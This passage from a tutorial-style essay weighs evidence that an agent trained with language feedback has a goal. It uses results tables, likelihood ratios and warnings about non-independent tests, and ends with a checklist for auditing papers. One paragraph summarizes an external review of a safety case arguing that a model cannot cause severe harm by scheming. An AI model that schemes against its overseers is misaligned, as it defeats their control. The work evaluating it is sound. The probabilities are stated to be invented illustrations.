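| Starting model | 4% | 48% | 79% | 0.15 |
| Starting model after random rewards | 9% | 64% | 80% | 0.31 |
| Clone | 77% | 74% | 85% | 0.38 |
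| Clone with filtered rollouts | 83% | 79% | 86% | 0.44 |
| Scrambled feedback | 82% | 78% | 86% | 0.43 |
| Scalar feedback | 90% | 86% | 88% | 0.66 |
| Language feedback | 91% | 88% | 90% | 0.70 |

The language-trained agent passes the conflict, decoding and editing tests. The plain clone passes the conflict and decoding tests, although the target was always on the left in its demonstrations. Its ability to pass them probably comes from the pretrained model. That model completes only 4% of ordinary layouts, as in the first set of results, but it already chooses the target's arm more often than chance, and does so even more often after training with random rewards.

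The investigator can claim that the agent's turns depend on which key the mission specifies, and that the agent outperforms the filtered clone by eight points on ordinary layouts. The results don't show that feedback gave the agent the goal, because its lead over the filtered clone on conflict layouts is nine points, well short of the 20-point minimum set in advance.

The editing test allows a smaller claim. Feedback may have strengthened the link between the represented goal and the turn, since the edit redirects the agent more reliably than it redirects the clones. But the clones might instead store the goal in several layers, so the investigator should also try editing several layers at once. The scalar group scores 0.66, so any strengthening probably doesn't depend on the feedback being in words.

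### How far each result should move belief

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities in the next table are invented judgements about the claim that the agent's turns depend on the target.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
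|---|---|---|---|
| Beats every clone on ordinary layouts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| Fails the conflict test by turning left | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Passes the conflict test | 0.80 | 0.08 | 10 |
| Passes the decoding test | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Passes the editing test | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |

Beating the clones barely changes the odds of this claim. In the first set of results, someone who starts at even odds ends at 1.3 × 0.06, or about 0.08 to 1, a probability of 7%. Multiplying the two factors is reasonable because clumsiness is the most obvious cause that could affect both results, and the agent reliably picked up the key when placed beside it.

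A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the claim by 10. Someone who gave the claim odds of 1 to 9 before the conflict test should end at 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%. Reading the ratio to mean that the claim is ten times as likely to be true as false is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against it.

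The inputs are also uncertain. If agents without a goal might pass the conflict test anywhere from 4% to 16% of the time, the ratio lies between 5 and 20. The University of Dundee's *2.6 Communicating uncertainty* gives examples of reporting such a range, or a verbal equivalent such as "moderate support". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports only verbal categories. The reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. They asked the same question about each piece of evidence, but considered the probabilities too subjective and the evidence too interdependent for numerical estimates.

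### Why the ratios may not multiply

In the second set of results, multiplying the ratios for the three passed tests gives 10 × 2 × 6 = 120, which turns even odds into a probability of 99%. This is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing the result of one test doesn't help us predict the others. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this a strong assumption in medicine. If two tests tend to give false positives for the same patients, requiring both to be positive removes fewer false positives than we would expect from multiplying their error rates.

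Suppose the program that generates the layouts always puts the target one square closer to the junction than the other key. A policy that represents the colour of the nearer key and goes to that key would pass all three tests, whatever the mission was. Let the chance of an unnoticed flaw like this be 5%, and assume that with the flaw an agent without the goal always passes. This 5% is already part of the false-pass rates in the table. Without the flaw, those rates fall to about 3%, 42% and 5%, so the probability that an agent without the goal passes all three is

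0.05 + 0.95 × (0.032 × 0.42 × 0.053) ≈ 0.051

An agent with the goal passes all three with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43. The combined ratio is 0.43/0.051 = 8.5 instead of 120, which raises even odds to a probability of 89%.

That is slightly less than the ratio of 10 for the conflict test alone. An agent that passes the conflict test without the goal probably did so because of the flaw. It is then certain to pass the other two tests, whereas an agent with the goal sometimes fails them. The combined ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however many tests share the flaw. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* makes the same point about repeated medical tests, which lead to a certain diagnosis only if they remain conditionally independent.

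Repeating the conflict test with the target further away is therefore better than adding another test on the same layouts. If the agent still passes, nearness can't explain the result, and the ratio for the conflict test rises to about 25.

The claim that *feedback* gave the agent its goal needs its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the clone would have a 10% chance of passing the conflict test if this claim were true and an 80% chance if the goal came from somewhere else. The clone's pass then has a ratio of 1/8, which lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 11%. The starting model's results also count against the claim, but multiplying by them too would count much of the same evidence twice, because the clone was built from that model. The second set of results therefore makes it more likely that the agent has a goal and less likely that the goal came from feedback.

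### A checklist for someone else's paper

| Sign in the paper | What may have happened | Run that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The only baseline is a clone of the demonstrations | More practice produced the gain | A clone trained on as many of its own successful rollouts |
| The clone scores below its starting model | The baseline was badly trained | The clone again, with as many tuning runs as the agent |
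| Comments continue during testing, or an episode ends only after a correct answer | The agent used live hints | The same test with identical messages after right and wrong answers |
| Comments arrive at every step, but the numerical reward comes only at the end | Timing mattered, not words | A number at the moment of each comment |
| A stronger model writes comments that contain solutions | The agent copied the solutions | A clone of the stronger model's own solutions |
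| The paper reports the best run, or gives no number of test tasks | The gap is noise | All seeds on the same large set of new tasks |
| The gain is on a public benchmark older than the model | The model had seen the answers | Random rewards, newly generated tasks and a second family of models |
| The goal and the usual action coincide in every test | The agent repeats the action | A conflict test, with a check that the agent can reach the goal |
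| Researchers decode a goal only from the trained agent | The goal was there before feedback | The same probe on the clone and the starting model |
| An edit changes only the next move | The edit changed an action, not a goal | The same edit in layouts that require different turns |
| Several tests use one layout generator, and the paper counts each as separate support | One flaw let the agent pass them all | The tests again on layouts from an independently written generator |
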